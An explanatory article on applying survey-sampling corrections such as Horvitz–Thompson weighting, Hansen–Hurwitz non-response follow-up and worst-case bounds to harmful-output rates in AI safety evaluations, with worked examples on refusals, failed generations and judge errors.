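# Survey correction methods for harmful-output rates in AI evaluations with refusals, failed generations and judge errors

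## Survey estimation and the AI evaluation pipeline

AI developers and outside testers measure how often a language model produces harmful text by sending it prompts, labelling the outputs and reporting the harmful share. This harmful-output rate is an estimate because testers try only some of the prompts people might send, some attempts return nothing usable, and the judge, a classifier or second language model that does most of the labelling, makes mistakes. Survey statisticians have worked on the same problems since the 1940s. They question a sample of households or firms, some of which never answer, and some of the answers they get are wrong. Each of their corrections works only under certain conditions, so one that works for a mail survey may not work for a language model.

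### One evaluation from prompt to rate

Suppose an evaluator has a list of 100,000 prompts, draws 1,000 at random with equal chances, and sends each to the model once. The model refuses 600 and answers 300. The other 100 attempts are failed generations (timeouts, truncated runs and crashes). A refusal filter, often just a search for stock apologies, marks the 600 refusals as harmless. The judge reads only the 300 answers and flags 54 as harmful. The evaluator drops the failed generations and reports a harmful-output rate of 54 out of 900, or 6.0%.

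Now suppose the true outcomes were known. Of the 300 answers, 60 are harmful. The judge correctly flags 42 of these (70% sensitivity) and wrongly flags 12 of the 240 harmless answers (95% specificity). Of the 100 failed generations, 30 would have been harmful had they finished. The true harmful-output rate is therefore (60 + 30) / 1,000, or 9.0%.

| Result of the attempt | Attempts | Truly harmful | Recorded as harmful |
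|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer | 300 | 60 | 54 (42 rightly, 12 wrongly) |
| Failed generation | 100 | 30, had they finished | no label |
| All | 1,000 | 90 | 54 |

Published evaluations handle refusals and failed generations differently. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of supervision systems that screen prompts and outputs for harm, excludes truncated and unparseable replies from its rates and marks the affected rates with an asterisk. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological misuse. Their non-compliance rate counts every query that ended without compliant content, whether the model wrote a refusal or the provider's filter silently dropped the reply. They also report a second estimate based on written refusals alone. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation,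 and Benchmarking*, dropped three refusals from a safety sample and analysed the remaining 141 outputs. The choice affects the reported rate, which would fall to 5.4% in the example if the evaluator counted failed generations as harmless.

Judge models can also fail to return a verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that 1,000 calls to one Claude Sonnet judge produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies. That judge was rating the relevance of medical documents, so the proportions are weak evidence about harm judges, but harm judges read more alarming text, which could also prompt refusals.

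An estimated harmful-output rate can look about right even when most of the harmful labels behind it are wrong. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 outputs from two models. One annotator, the paper's first author, had found 48 of the outputs harmful, or 4.6%. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 58, or 5.6%, which is only about one percentage point higher. But just 13 of those flags matched the annotator's, so the classifier missed 35 of the 48 and flagged 45 others. The refusal filter is open to the same errors. Simple phrase matching missed 7 of the 48 and counted 27 outputs that the annotator had not found harmful.

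*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, the international network formerly known as the network of AI safety institutes, recommends checking a judge against human labels on a representative sample. It mainly covers capability tests and excludes refusal testing, so it does not address how to handle missing outputs when estimating harmful-output rates.

### Population, estimand and bias

The population is the full set of units that a claim is about. The sampling frame is the list the evaluator samples from, here the 100,000 prompts. A frame can leave out part of the population, as a web survey leaves out households without internet, and weighting the sample cannot add the missing units. The harmful-output rate depends heavily on the choice of population. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same four models on plain and adversarially rewritten Chinese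 queries. The share of unsafe responses ranged from 0.93% to 3.35% on the plain queries and from 11.68% to 30.05% on the rewritten ones.

The estimand is the quantity the evaluation is meant to estimate. In the example, it is the share of all attempts in the frame whose finished output would be harmful, counting refusals as harmless. Definitions that exclude refusals or failures give different rates.

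A unit's inclusion probability is its chance of entering the sample, which the sampling plan fixes in advance. Each prompt in the example has an inclusion probability of 1,000/100,000, or 0.01, so each sampled prompt stands for 100 prompts on the list. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, set out the general rule, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each sampled value by its inclusion probability, adds up the results, and divides the total by the population size. If every unit has an inclusion probability above zero, this estimator is design-unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true population mean over all the samples the plan could produce, with no model of the data assumed. This works because a unit with inclusion probability π enters the sample a fraction π of the time and counts 1/π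 times when it does, so on average it counts once.

Bias is the difference between that long-run average and the estimand, and variance measures how widely individual estimates spread around the same average. The sampling plan guarantees zero bias only if the evaluator records a correct value for every unit drawn, and this condition fails in two ways in the example.

### Fixed values and fresh draws

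Classical survey theory treats each unit's value as a fixed number, such as a nurse's year of birth, so chance enters only through the selection of the sample. A language model, however, may refuse a prompt on one attempt and give a harmful answer to it on another. Each prompt therefore has a probability of harm, and the estimand is the average of those probabilities over the frame. A single response per prompt still gives an unbiased estimate of that average. But the estimate would have some random error even if an evaluator sent all 100,000 prompts once, whereas a complete census of fixed values would have none.

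The list of prompts raises the same issue. An evaluator may care only about these 100,000 prompts, or may treat them as a sample from a wider population of similar requests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) treats these as two estimands, benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. *New Report*, NIST's summary of that work, points out that two models can differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the wider population, because the second comparison must also account for chance in which questions the benchmark contains. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) uses the wider population throughout and writes the target as an expected value over a distribution of inputs and the model's distribution of outputs.

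### Why more prompts do not help

Three kinds of error separate the reported 6.0% from the truth in general. Sampling error comes from having tried 1,000 prompts and not all of them. Non-response is a sampled unit whose value counts toward the estimand but which the evaluator never observed; the failed generations are non-response here. Measurement error is a wrong recorded value, such as a harmful answer that the judge passed as harmless. (To keep the arithmetic clean, the example has a sample that mirrors the frame exactly, so its sampling error happens to be nil.)

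The bias of the reported rate splits into a part for the judge and a part for the missing outputs:

bias = (share flagged among returned outputs − share harmful among returned outputs) + (share missing) × (share harmful among returned outputs − share harmful among missing outputs)

The evaluator received 900 outputs, of which 60 (6.67%) were harmful. Judge error contributes 6.00 − 6.67 = −0.67 points, and missing outputs contribute 0.10 × (6.67 − 30.00) = −2.33 points. Together, they make the reported rate 3 points too low.

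That formula does not include the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the reported rate is about 0.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 7.6%. With 10,000 prompts and the same failure and error rates, the interval narrows to between 5.5% and 6.5%. Both intervals exclude the true rate of 9.0%, but the larger evaluation looks more trustworthy because its interval is narrower.

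A large mail survey produced the same result. Smith (2009), in *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey*, reports that a questionnaire sent to about 100,000 nurses in California drew about 28,000 replies, 6.0% of them from men. The researchers then used payments and a shorter questionnaire to get answers from more than 90% of a small random sample of the nurses who had not replied. Of those who answered, 10.6% were men, which brought the combined estimate to 9.4%. The non-response bias was 3.4 points, compared with a sampling error of roughly 0.14 points on the 28,000 replies.

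Judge error behaves in much the same way, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the classifier from HarmBench, a widely used red-teaming benchmark, missed 16 of the 26 harmful outputs from one model, and 14 of those 16 answered requests for misinformation. More prompts of that kind would produce more such misses. Messing makes a related point about variance, adapting the survey idea of "total survey error" to AI evaluation. In the safety sample of 141 outputs, with three judges, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated rate. Averaging over more judges reduces that component but adding prompts does not, so in Messing's simulations ordinary confidence intervals missed the true value more often as the number of items grew. Human labels are still needed to check whether the judges are right, because Messing's method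 measures only how much they disagree. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues more generally that adding benchmark items can improve precision within the tested operation without supporting a claim that reaches beyond it.

### Missing at random

Whether missing outputs cause bias depends on why they are missing. Outputs are missing at random if, once the observed variables are taken into account, an output's chance of going missing does not depend on whether it is harmful. In symbols, let Y be 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, let R be 1 if the output arrived and 0 if it did not, and let X stand for what the evaluator knows about every attempt. The condition is

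P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1 | X).

The name misleads many newcomers, since it allows missing outputs to be far more harmful than the rest, provided that X explains the difference.

In this hypothetical example, which ignores judge errors, X is the length of the text requested. Of the 1,000 prompts, 250 ask for long outputs, and all 100 failures are among these because long outputs run into the time limit. Of the 150 long outputs that were completed, 45 (30%) are harmful, as are 15 (2%) of the 750 short ones. If the time limit cuts off long outputs regardless of their content, the missing ones are also 30% harmful, and the evaluator can recover the true harmful-output rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of the prompts: 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 2% = 9.0%.

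Suppose instead that a filter on the provider's side reads each long output as the model writes it and cuts off many of the harmful ones, so that 60 of the 100 missing outputs would have been harmful rather than 30. The true rate is then 12.0%, but the weighted estimate is still 9.0% because the data the evaluator can see are the same as before. The missing-at-random assumption no longer holds, and the evaluator can't tell this from the returned outputs. The evaluator has to know why the outputs are missing or obtain some of the missing values.

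In the runs described in *BELLS-O*, when Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked a reply, it came back empty with a code that marked the block. Jin and colleagues found silent drops at rates of up to 78.6%. An evaluator who groups such replies with network timeouts is combining replies that are missing because of harm with replies that are missing for reasons that probably have little to do with it.

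Non-response can also bias the results for some questions in a survey but not others. The California nurses who ignored the first mailing were more likely to be men than those who answered it, but both groups averaged 2.18 on a 14-item scale about their hospitals. Evaluators who report several kinds of harm should likewise expect missing data to bias some rates more than others.

### Two results named after Hansen and Hurwitz

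Two results useful to AI evaluators are named after Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, statisticians at the US Census Bureau, and are easy to confuse with each other.

The 1943 result is an estimator for units drawn with unequal probabilities. *Unequal probability sampling*, a textbook chapter, gives it for m independent draws with replacement, where each draw selects unit i with probability pᵢ and observes its value yᵢ. The average of yᵢ/pᵢ over the draws estimates the population total, and it is unbiased if every pᵢ is above zero. A prompt ten times as likely to be drawn as another therefore gets a tenth of the weight. Unequal probabilities are used to make sampling more efficient. In *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling*, Hansen and Hurwitz (1949) recall their earlier finding that it is sometimes better to select units with probability proportional to their size,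 and they work out which probabilities give the smallest variance for a fixed cost.

Mail questionnaires were far cheaper than personal interviews, but many went unanswered, whereas interviews got nearly complete answers. *The Problem of Non-Response in Sample Surveys* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 1946) proposed mailing more questionnaires than the survey needed and then interviewing a random sample of the people who did not reply. Smith's colleagues used this method on the nurses.

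The 1943 estimator corrects for the statistician's own selection of units, which has known probabilities. It does not correct for units that were drawn but gave no value. The 1946 method handles nonresponse, where the probabilities of responding are unknown, by drawing a new random sample from the nonrespondents. It fully corrects for nonresponse only if everyone in that second sample answers. Both methods assume that each recorded value is correct, so neither corrects for judge errors.

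### The question in exact form

Y, R and X are defined as above, and J is the recorded label, which is 1 if the judge flags the output and 0 if the judge passes it or the filter sets it aside as a refusal. The estimand θ is the average of Y over a stated population of prompts and draws. The evaluator knows X for every sampled attempt, sees J only where R = 1, and sees Y only for a human-labelled subsample of the outputs that arrived. Dropping the missing outputs and trusting the labels gives an estimate that converges to P(J = 1 | R = 1) as the sample grows. This limit equals θ only if both parts of the bias are zero or they cancel.

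When an evaluation has both missing outputs and wrong labels, which estimators θ̂, computed from X, R, J and the human labels, satisfy E(θ̂) = θ? What assumptions does this require about the sampling plan, the causes of the missing outputs and the judge's errors?

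## When a refusal is an answer and when it is missing data

The estimand θ counts a refusal as a harmless output. This makes sense if the evaluator wants to know how often people receive harmful text, since someone who gets a refusal receives none. But some evaluations are meant to find out what the model would have written had it answered. In those evaluations, the same 600 refusals are missing values, because the evaluator can't observe that answer.

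### Three estimands

Let A be 1 if the model answers a prompt and 0 if it refuses. Let H be 1 if an answer to that prompt would be harmful, whether or not the model gives one. An output is harmful only if both are 1, so Y = A × H. An evaluator could be after any of three quantities:

- Harm per attempt is P(A = 1 and H = 1). A refusal is an observed harmless output.
- Harm among answered prompts is P(H = 1 | A = 1). Refusals drop out of both the numerator and the denominator.
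- Harm had the model answered is P(H = 1). A refusal is a missing value, because the evaluator never sees H for that prompt.

Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 prompts once each. The model refuses 600 and answers 350, 35 of them harmfully. The other 50 attempts fail. Assume for now that every label is correct.

| Estimand | Treatment of the 600 refusals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per attempt | Harmless | 3.5% to 8.5% |
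| Harm among answered prompts | Left out | 10% |
| Harm had the model answered | Missing | 3.5% to 68.5% |

Harm per attempt is a suitable measure for deciding whether to release a model or which of two safeguards to use. A company that receives a million requests like the ones on the list can expect between 35,000 and 85,000 harmful replies, ignoring sampling error.

Harm among answered prompts describes the text that the model produces. A team that filters the model's answers can use it to work out how much harmful text the filter has to catch. But it is a poor basis for comparing models, because each model's refusals determine which prompts count. Suppose an update makes the model refuse 200 more prompts, all of which it used to answer harmlessly. Users receive as many harmful replies as before, but harm among answered prompts rises from 10% (35/350) to 23% (35/150).

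Capability tests usually need to estimate how harmful a model's responses would have been had it answered. A tester may want to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack if someone got past its refusals, either with a jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat safeguards) or by retraining a model whose weights are public. NAAIMES advises that evaluators who want the upper limit of a capability may need to adjust their prompts over successive runs to reduce refusals. They should also record whether safeguards were on or off, and justify the choice. NAAIMES recommends tuning the prompts on separate test items and suggests, as a starting point, keeping 20–30% of the items for the final result. With 1,000 prompts, that leaves only 200 to 300 for the estimate, so the evaluator gets fewer refusals but more sampling error.

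This third estimand is also incomplete until the evaluator says how the refusal would be removed. A reworded prompt, a version of the model trained without refusals, and a direct change to the model's internal activations could each produce a different result. Some jailbreaks may also lower the quality of the model's answers, which would lead the evaluator to underestimate what the model can do.

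### Worst-case bounds

The ranges in the table are worst-case bounds, which the economist Charles Manski developed into a general method around 1990. Let R be 1 if the evaluator observed the value that counts toward the estimand. Then

P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | R = 1) × P(R = 1) + P(Y = 1 | R = 0) × P(R = 0),

with H in place of Y for harm had the model answered. The evaluator can estimate everything on the right except P(Y = 1 | R = 0), the harmful share among the missing values. That share must lie between 0 and 1, so setting it to 0 gives the lower bound and setting it to 1 gives the upper bound.

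For harm per attempt, the evaluator has 950 values (600 refusals and 350 answers) and is missing 50. The bounds are 35/1,000 = 3.5% and (35 + 50)/1,000 = 8.5%. For harm if the model had always answered, the evaluator has only the 350 answers and is missing 650 values, so the upper bound is (35 + 650)/1,000 = 68.5%.

The gap between the bounds equals the missing share, however many prompts the evaluator sends. It is 5 percentage points in one case and 65 in the other. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. Extending the range for harm per attempt by 1.96 standard errors at each end gives 2.4% to 10.2%.

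The 10% in the table is the harmful share of the answers received, and using only those answers is itself a choice. Some of the 50 failed attempts might have become answers. If the estimand includes those, the rate could be anywhere from 35/400 (8.75%) to 85/400 (21.25%).

Even wide bounds can show which of two models has the higher harmful-output rate. If a second model had no failures and gave 100 harmful replies to the same 1,000 prompts, its rate of 10.0% would be higher than the first model's no matter what the failed attempts would have contained. If it gave 60, the evaluator could not tell which model had the higher rate.

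To get a narrower range from the same data, the evaluator has to assume something about the missing values. Dropping the 50 failures gives 35/950, or 3.7%, which is correct only if failed attempts would have been harmful as often as the other attempts, refusals included. A weaker assumption is that failed attempts would have been harmful no more often than the answers were. The harmful-output rate per attempt is then between 3.5% and 4.0%.

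Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so an evaluator estimating how often the model would give harmful answers if it answered every prompt might assume that refused prompts would yield them at least as often as answered ones. This assumption raises the lower bound from 3.5% to 9.5% but leaves the upper bound at 68.5%. It could be wrong, for example if the model refuses many innocent requests because they contain an alarming word. Re-running some of the failed or refused prompts can replace part of the guesswork with data.

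### Bias audits

A bias audit compares how a model treats different groups. If the model refuses requests about one group more often, that group gets worse service, so the audit should count refusals as an outcome. Many audits instead discard refusals before scoring. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested what that step removes.

The researchers built two datasets of 360 responses each. For each dataset, they wrote 60 prompts about American or North Korean people with current or past mental health conditions, each in two versions, and sent both versions to three small open models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The prompts in the first dataset asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person. Those in the second asked what should be done, for example about a request for housing assistance. The researchers then scored the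 responses for bias with two word lists (Bias-Lexicon and HurtLex), a toxicity classifier and four language-model judges.

Only Llama refused. In the first dataset, it refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 2.15. In the second, it refused 58 North Korean prompts and 33 American ones, a ratio of 1.76. Discarding the 154 refusals also removed this disparity from the data.

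Kashif and colleagues then put the refusals back and scored everything again. The table gives the ratio of the North Korean bias score to the American one for the four instruments whose ratios changed. A ratio above 1 means the bias score was higher for the responses about North Koreans.

| Instrument | Feelings dataset, without refusals | With refusals | Actions dataset, without refusals | With refusals |
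|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| HurtLex | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Llama judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | undefined | undefined |

Three of the four instruments measured less bias against North Koreans when refusals were included. Most of the drop comes from the larger denominators. The first dataset had 180 responses per nationality, and excluding refusals left 137 North Korean and 160 American responses. If an instrument flags no refusals, including them multiplies the North Korean rate by 137/180 and the American rate by 160/180, which lowers the ratio between them by about 14%. For the Llama judge, this predicts a fall from 2.38 to 2.04, and the measured value was 2.03.

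HurtLex's ratios moved in the opposite direction because the software split "I can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on HurtLex's list of hurtful words. Without that entry, the ratios with refusals included were 0.77 and 0.97. Both Gemma judges flagged most responses of every kind, so their ratios stayed near 1. The toxicity classifier flagged no refusals.

The Llama judge flagged 17 of the 154 refusals, and in 10 of them it labeled the refusal itself as unequal service. But it applied the same reasoning to refusals of American prompts. A judge that evaluates one response at a time can't be used to determine which group the model refuses more often, however accurate it is on each response.

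The lower ratios are valid estimates of biased text per attempt, since the model wrote less about North Koreans and therefore less that was biased. But they don't measure unequal refusal. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate separately from the bias in the answers the model gave. Himelstein and colleagues, whose work they discuss, instead steer the model past its refusals and score what it writes, which in effect estimates how biased its answers would have been if it hadn't refused.

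The study shows that discarding refusals can hide a large disparity, but not how common this is, because all the refusals came from one model with 8 billion parameters. The model may also have refused prompts about North Koreans because of sanctions rather than nationality itself.

One of the two refusal ratios also depended on how the filter handled apostrophes. The filter searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but Llama used a curly one in 20 of its refusals of North Korean prompts in the second dataset. The original filter counted these as answers, leaving 38 refusals of North Korean prompts and 33 of American ones, a ratio of 1.15. After the researchers made the apostrophes uniform, the North Korean count rose to 58 and the ratio to 1.76. An audit using the original filter would have found almost no difference in refusals and would have scored 20 refusals as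 clean answers.

### Timeouts, filters and other hard cases

Many attempts end in neither a clear refusal nor a complete answer. How to classify them depends mainly on what the evaluator is testing. An event counts as part of the result if a user of the tested product would also have encountered it, and as missing data if it happened only because of the evaluator's set-up.

| Event | Harm per attempt | Harm had the model answered |
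|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | Harmless | Missing |
| Partial refusal | Label the text | Label the text, though a fuller answer might be worse |
| Evaluator's connection or server fails | Missing | Missing |
| Evaluator's time or length limit cuts off a run | Harmful if harm has already occurred, otherwise missing | Same |
| Product's own limit cuts off a run | Label what the user received | Harmful if harm has already occurred, otherwise missing |
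| Provider's filter blocks a reply, whole system under test | Harmless if nothing harmful got through | Missing |
| Provider's filter blocks a reply, model alone under test | Missing | Missing |
| Judge returns no verdict | Output observed, label missing | Output observed, label missing |

A timeout is usually missing data, unless the evaluator causes it on purpose. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance on benchmark tests, recommends injecting errors and timeouts to see how AI agents (models that carry out tasks in steps, using tools such as a web browser) handle them. In such a test, what the agent does after the timeout is the result.

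When an agent run stops early, often only part of its data is missing. The Princeton researchers used a language model to check full records of agents' actions against set rules. On a customer-service benchmark, the most common violations were incorrect charges or refunds. If an agent issues a wrong refund in its fifth step and hits the evaluator's limit in its fiftieth, the evaluator already knows the run was harmful. The outcome is unknown only if the run had done no harm before it stopped. In the worked example, suppose 20 of the 50 failures were agent runs that stopped early and 4 of these had already done harm. The lower bound for harm per attempt would rise from 3.5% to 3.9%, and the upper bound would stay at 8.5%.

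A length limit can also be part of the estimand. Kashif and colleagues capped responses at 300 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one) and scored the resulting text. Their results therefore measure bias only in the first 300 tokens of each response.

How to count replies blocked by a provider's filter depends on whether the evaluator is testing the model alone or the whole system. Suppose a filter caused 20 of the 50 failures. If the evaluator is testing the whole system, and the filter let no harmful text through, those 20 attempts are harmless and the range for harm per attempt narrows to between 3.5% and 6.5%. If the evaluator is testing the model alone, all 50 values are still missing, and the 20 blocked replies may well have been harmful, since the filter exists to stop harmful text. Jin and colleagues' main non-compliance rate, which included replies that the provider silently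 dropped, suits a test of the whole system. If a filter cuts off a reply after the user has read part of it, the evaluator should label that part.

In a partial refusal, the model declines or hedges but still provides something. The evaluator has the text and should label it like any other answer. A phrase search can easily mistake it for a full refusal. When Kashif and colleagues read the 67 responses their filter had caught in the first dataset, they found 4 substantive answers with a refusal phrase in the middle, all to North Korean prompts. Hedging also followed a different pattern from refusal. Of the responses left after filtering, 28 of 160 about Americans opened with a disclaimer about being an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. The researchers therefore recommend a third category for responses that give a disclaimer and then answer.

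Their filter also treated any reply under 50 characters as a refusal. This made no difference in their data, because every reply that short also contained a refusal phrase. In an evaluation with crashes, however, the rule would count empty replies as refusals. In the worked example, it could count all 50 failed generations as harmless and give a harm per attempt of 3.5%, the lowest value the data allow.

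If the judge returns no verdict, a person can still read the output and label it, so the evaluator doesn't need to run the model again. Counting the output as harmless is a guess. Kashif and colleagues made this guess for two refusals on which the smaller Gemma judge gave no usable verdict. The judge had flagged all 152 other refusals, so the guess was probably wrong both times, although it barely affected the results. Such guesses would matter much more with a judge that often fails to give a verdict, like the one in *JudgeSense*.

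### What evaluators report

Kashif and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks such as SORRY-Bench and WildGuard report refusal rates separately. Official guidance on automated tests has concentrated on capabilities. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The announcement describes sections on choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results, but does not mention refusals or failed attempts.

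The comment from Princeton University goes through the draft practice by practice and doesn't mention them either. According to the comment, the draft covers debugging, statistical uncertainty and the wording of claims, and names two sources of random variation: the model's varying completions and the choice of test items. Neither accounts for the bias that missing outputs can cause. The draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item. Readers could then calculate worst-case bounds themselves, if the evaluator marks refusals and failures separately.

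NAAIMES, whose guidance builds on the NIST draft, defines a refusal as a model declining a task because of its safeguards. It treats refusals mainly as a problem to find and reduce, which fits capability tests. It says evaluators should read transcripts for "subtle refusal behaviours" and can search for common refusal phrases, but acknowledges that no robust method exists for avoiding unintended refusals.

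*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, tested twenty models on 225 short scenarios, each with two defensible choices, and measured how often each model chose the option that reflected a particular value. A refusal reveals no choice, so for this purpose it counts as missing data, just as a crash does. The researchers excluded both and reported that 2,658 of 148,500 English responses (1.79%) were missing, as were 2.07% of Russian responses and 2.53% of responses in a set of runs with a different randomness setting. Only 51 of the missing English responses were explicit refusals, and most of the rest were blank or unreadable.

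The researchers also checked whether dropping these responses affected their main result, how well the ranking of the models held up across conditions. When they filled in missing responses with the model's most common choice on the same scenario, their measure of agreement changed by at most 0.0051 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this method works only if the model gave at least one usable response to the scenario. It filled in 1,518 of the 2,658 missing English responses. The other 1,140 match the total from the 38 cases in which a model gave no usable response in any of its 30 runs on a scenario.

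The check therefore left out 43% of the missing responses, including all those from scenarios that a model never answered. Only four of the twenty models had such scenarios. Three of them had 11 each, or 4.9% of the total, so the share of choices reported for each of these three could be off by up to about 5 points over the full set of scenarios. By comparison, switching from English to Russian moved the models' scores by an average of 2.9 points on one of the benchmark's two value scales and 3.6 on the other.

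## Following up a sample of the missing outputs

An evaluator can often recover missing outputs instead of filling them in with guesses as Didenko and colleagues did. If recovering all of them is impractical, recovering a random sample is enough to remove the bias, under conditions that crashed runs can meet but refusals usually can't.

### The 1946 method

In their 1946 scheme for mail surveys, Hansen and Hurwitz worked out how many questionnaires to mail, and how many non-respondents to interview, to reach a given precision at the lowest cost. Sharma and Singh (2014), in *Method of Estimation in the Presence of Non-response and Measurement Errors Simultaneously*, set out the procedure. The surveyor mails a questionnaire to a simple random sample of n people, of whom n₁ reply and n₂ do not. The surveyor then picks one in k of the non-respondents at random, which makes r = n₂/k people, and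 interviews them. The estimate is

ȳ* = w₁·ȳ₁ + w₂·ȳ₂ᵣ

where w₁ = n₁/n and w₂ = n₂/n are the shares of the sample that did and did not reply, ȳ₁ is the mean among those who replied, and ȳ₂ᵣ is the mean among those interviewed. Each interviewed person therefore counts k times.

The proof that this estimator is design-unbiased starts with the mailed sample held fixed, so that only the choice of interviewees is random. The interviewees are a simple random sample of the n₂ non-respondents, so ȳ₂ᵣ equals, on average, the mean ȳ₂ that interviews with all n₂ would have given. The estimate is then w₁·ȳ₁ + w₂·ȳ₂ on average, which is the mean of the whole mailed sample. The mailed sample is itself a simple random sample, so when it varies too, its mean equals the population mean on average, and so does the estimate. This proof does not require non-respondents to resemble respondents.

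The variance splits in the same way:

V(ȳ*) = (1 − f)/n × S² + W₂(k − 1)/n × S₂²

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, S² is the variance of the measured value across the population, W₂ is the share of the population that would not reply, and S₂² is the variance among those people. The first term is the sampling error the survey would have had if everyone had replied. The second is the error added by interviewing only one in k, and it is zero when k = 1.

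Statistics agencies still use the method. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) reports on two rounds of the Canadian Social Survey in which only a random subsample got follow-up telephone calls.

### An example with failed runs

Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 runs, of which 100 fail. Of the other 900, 36 (4%) are harmful. The evaluator picks 50 of the failures at random and runs them again. All 50 finish, and 6 (12%) are harmful. The estimated harmful-output rate is

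0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 12% = 4.8%.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance of the values is roughly p(1 − p), where p is the harmful share. With k = 2 and a large frame, the variance of the estimate is about

(0.048 × 0.952)/1,000 + 0.1 × (2 − 1) × (0.12 × 0.88)/1,000 = 0.0000563,

and its square root, the standard error, is 0.75 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.3% to 6.3%. Dropping the failures would have given 4.0%, and the worst-case bounds without any re-runs would have been 3.6% and 13.6%. The 12% is an imprecise figure, since it comes from 50 runs, but it makes up only a tenth of the estimate. Re-running all 100 failures would have cut the standard error only to about 0.68 points.

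Whether half is the right share depends on what a re-run costs. Kim (2024), in *Statistics in Survey Sampling*, gives the share of non-respondents to follow up that gets the most precision for the money:

1/k = √[ (c₀ + c₁W₁)/c₂ × S₂²/(S² − W₂S₂²) ]

In an AI evaluation, c₀ would be the cost of making an attempt, c₁ the cost of labelling an output that arrives, W₁ the share of outputs that arrive, and c₂ the cost of re-running an attempt and labelling the result. It is worth following up more of the failures when re-runs are cheaper or when outcomes among the failures vary more. With the numbers above, the formula gives a share above 1 if a re-run costs less than about three times as much as an ordinary attempt, in which case the best choice is to re-run every failure. If a re-run costs about twelve times as much as an ordinary attempt, the best choice is to re-run half of them.

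Repeating a chat prompt usually costs no more than sending it the first time. Hansen and Hurwitz's sampling step is therefore mostly useful for expensive runs, such as agent tasks that take hours or need a person to reset the test environment.

### What the proof requires

The proof assumes that the prompts are a probability sample, that the missing outputs to follow up are chosen at random, that every follow-up produces a result, and that follow-ups measure the same quantity as the original attempts.

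If the evaluator picked the prompts by hand, the method still corrects for failures within that list, but the results can't support claims about any wider population.

A computer can easily choose the follow-up sample at random, but an evaluator in a hurry may skip this step. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018), in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, describe a similar temptation at the US Census Bureau, where analysts may chase "quick wins", the reluctant cases they think most resemble earlier respondents. An evaluator who re-runs the shortest failed tasks first and stops when the budget runs out does much the same. Replacing each failed prompt with a fresh one from the list is no better, because substitutes are not a sample of the non-respondents and tend to resemble the respondents, as Houseman points out in an early review, *Statistical Treatment of the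 Nonresponse Problem*.

Some outputs may arrive after the follow-up sample has gone out, for example from a batch job that the evaluator had written off. The sampled re-runs already represent those attempts, so adding the late outputs to the original 900 biases the estimate. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this bias but count late replies anyway, because many survey managers dislike discarding them. They keep the bias small by drawing the follow-up sample late in the collection period.

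Surveys of people rarely get a complete response at follow-up, though more than 90% of Smith's nurses responded. Thompson and colleagues expect some businesses not to respond to follow-up, and they reweight those that do, assuming the rest are missing at random. An evaluator can avoid that assumption by using worst-case bounds. If 10 of the 50 re-runs fail again and 6 of the other 40 are harmful, the harmful share among the 50 lies between 6/50 and 16/50, and the overall rate lies between 4.8% and 6.8%, ignoring sampling error. That range is 2 points wide, compared with 10 points before the follow-up.

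The requirement that the follow-up measure the same quantity as the first run is the hardest to check. In a survey, a person may tell an interviewer something different from what they would have written on a form. With a language model, the evaluator has to keep the version, instructions and randomness setting the same. The provider may update the model between the first run and the follow-up without the evaluator noticing.

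### Crashes, time limits and token limits

Crashes unrelated to the model's output can meet all of these conditions. For example, if a power cut interrupts 100 runs, the evaluator can pick 50 at random and repeat each one with the same model and settings until it finishes.

A re-run produces a new output and doesn't recover the lost one. *Estimation of Mean in Presence of Non Response Using Exponential Estimator* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2009) describes a population with two fixed groups, people who respond and people who don't, where each person has a fixed value. Prompts don't divide like this, because the same prompt may crash once and finish the next time. The method still works if, for each prompt, the chance of a crash doesn't depend on what the model was going to write. The new output then has the same chance of being harmful as the lost one.

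Crashes may still be more common on prompts that tend to produce harmful outputs. Dropping the failures would then bias the estimate, and the evaluator could use weighting to correct the bias only if they knew which features of the prompts mattered. They don't need to know this for a follow-up, because they go back to the prompts that failed.

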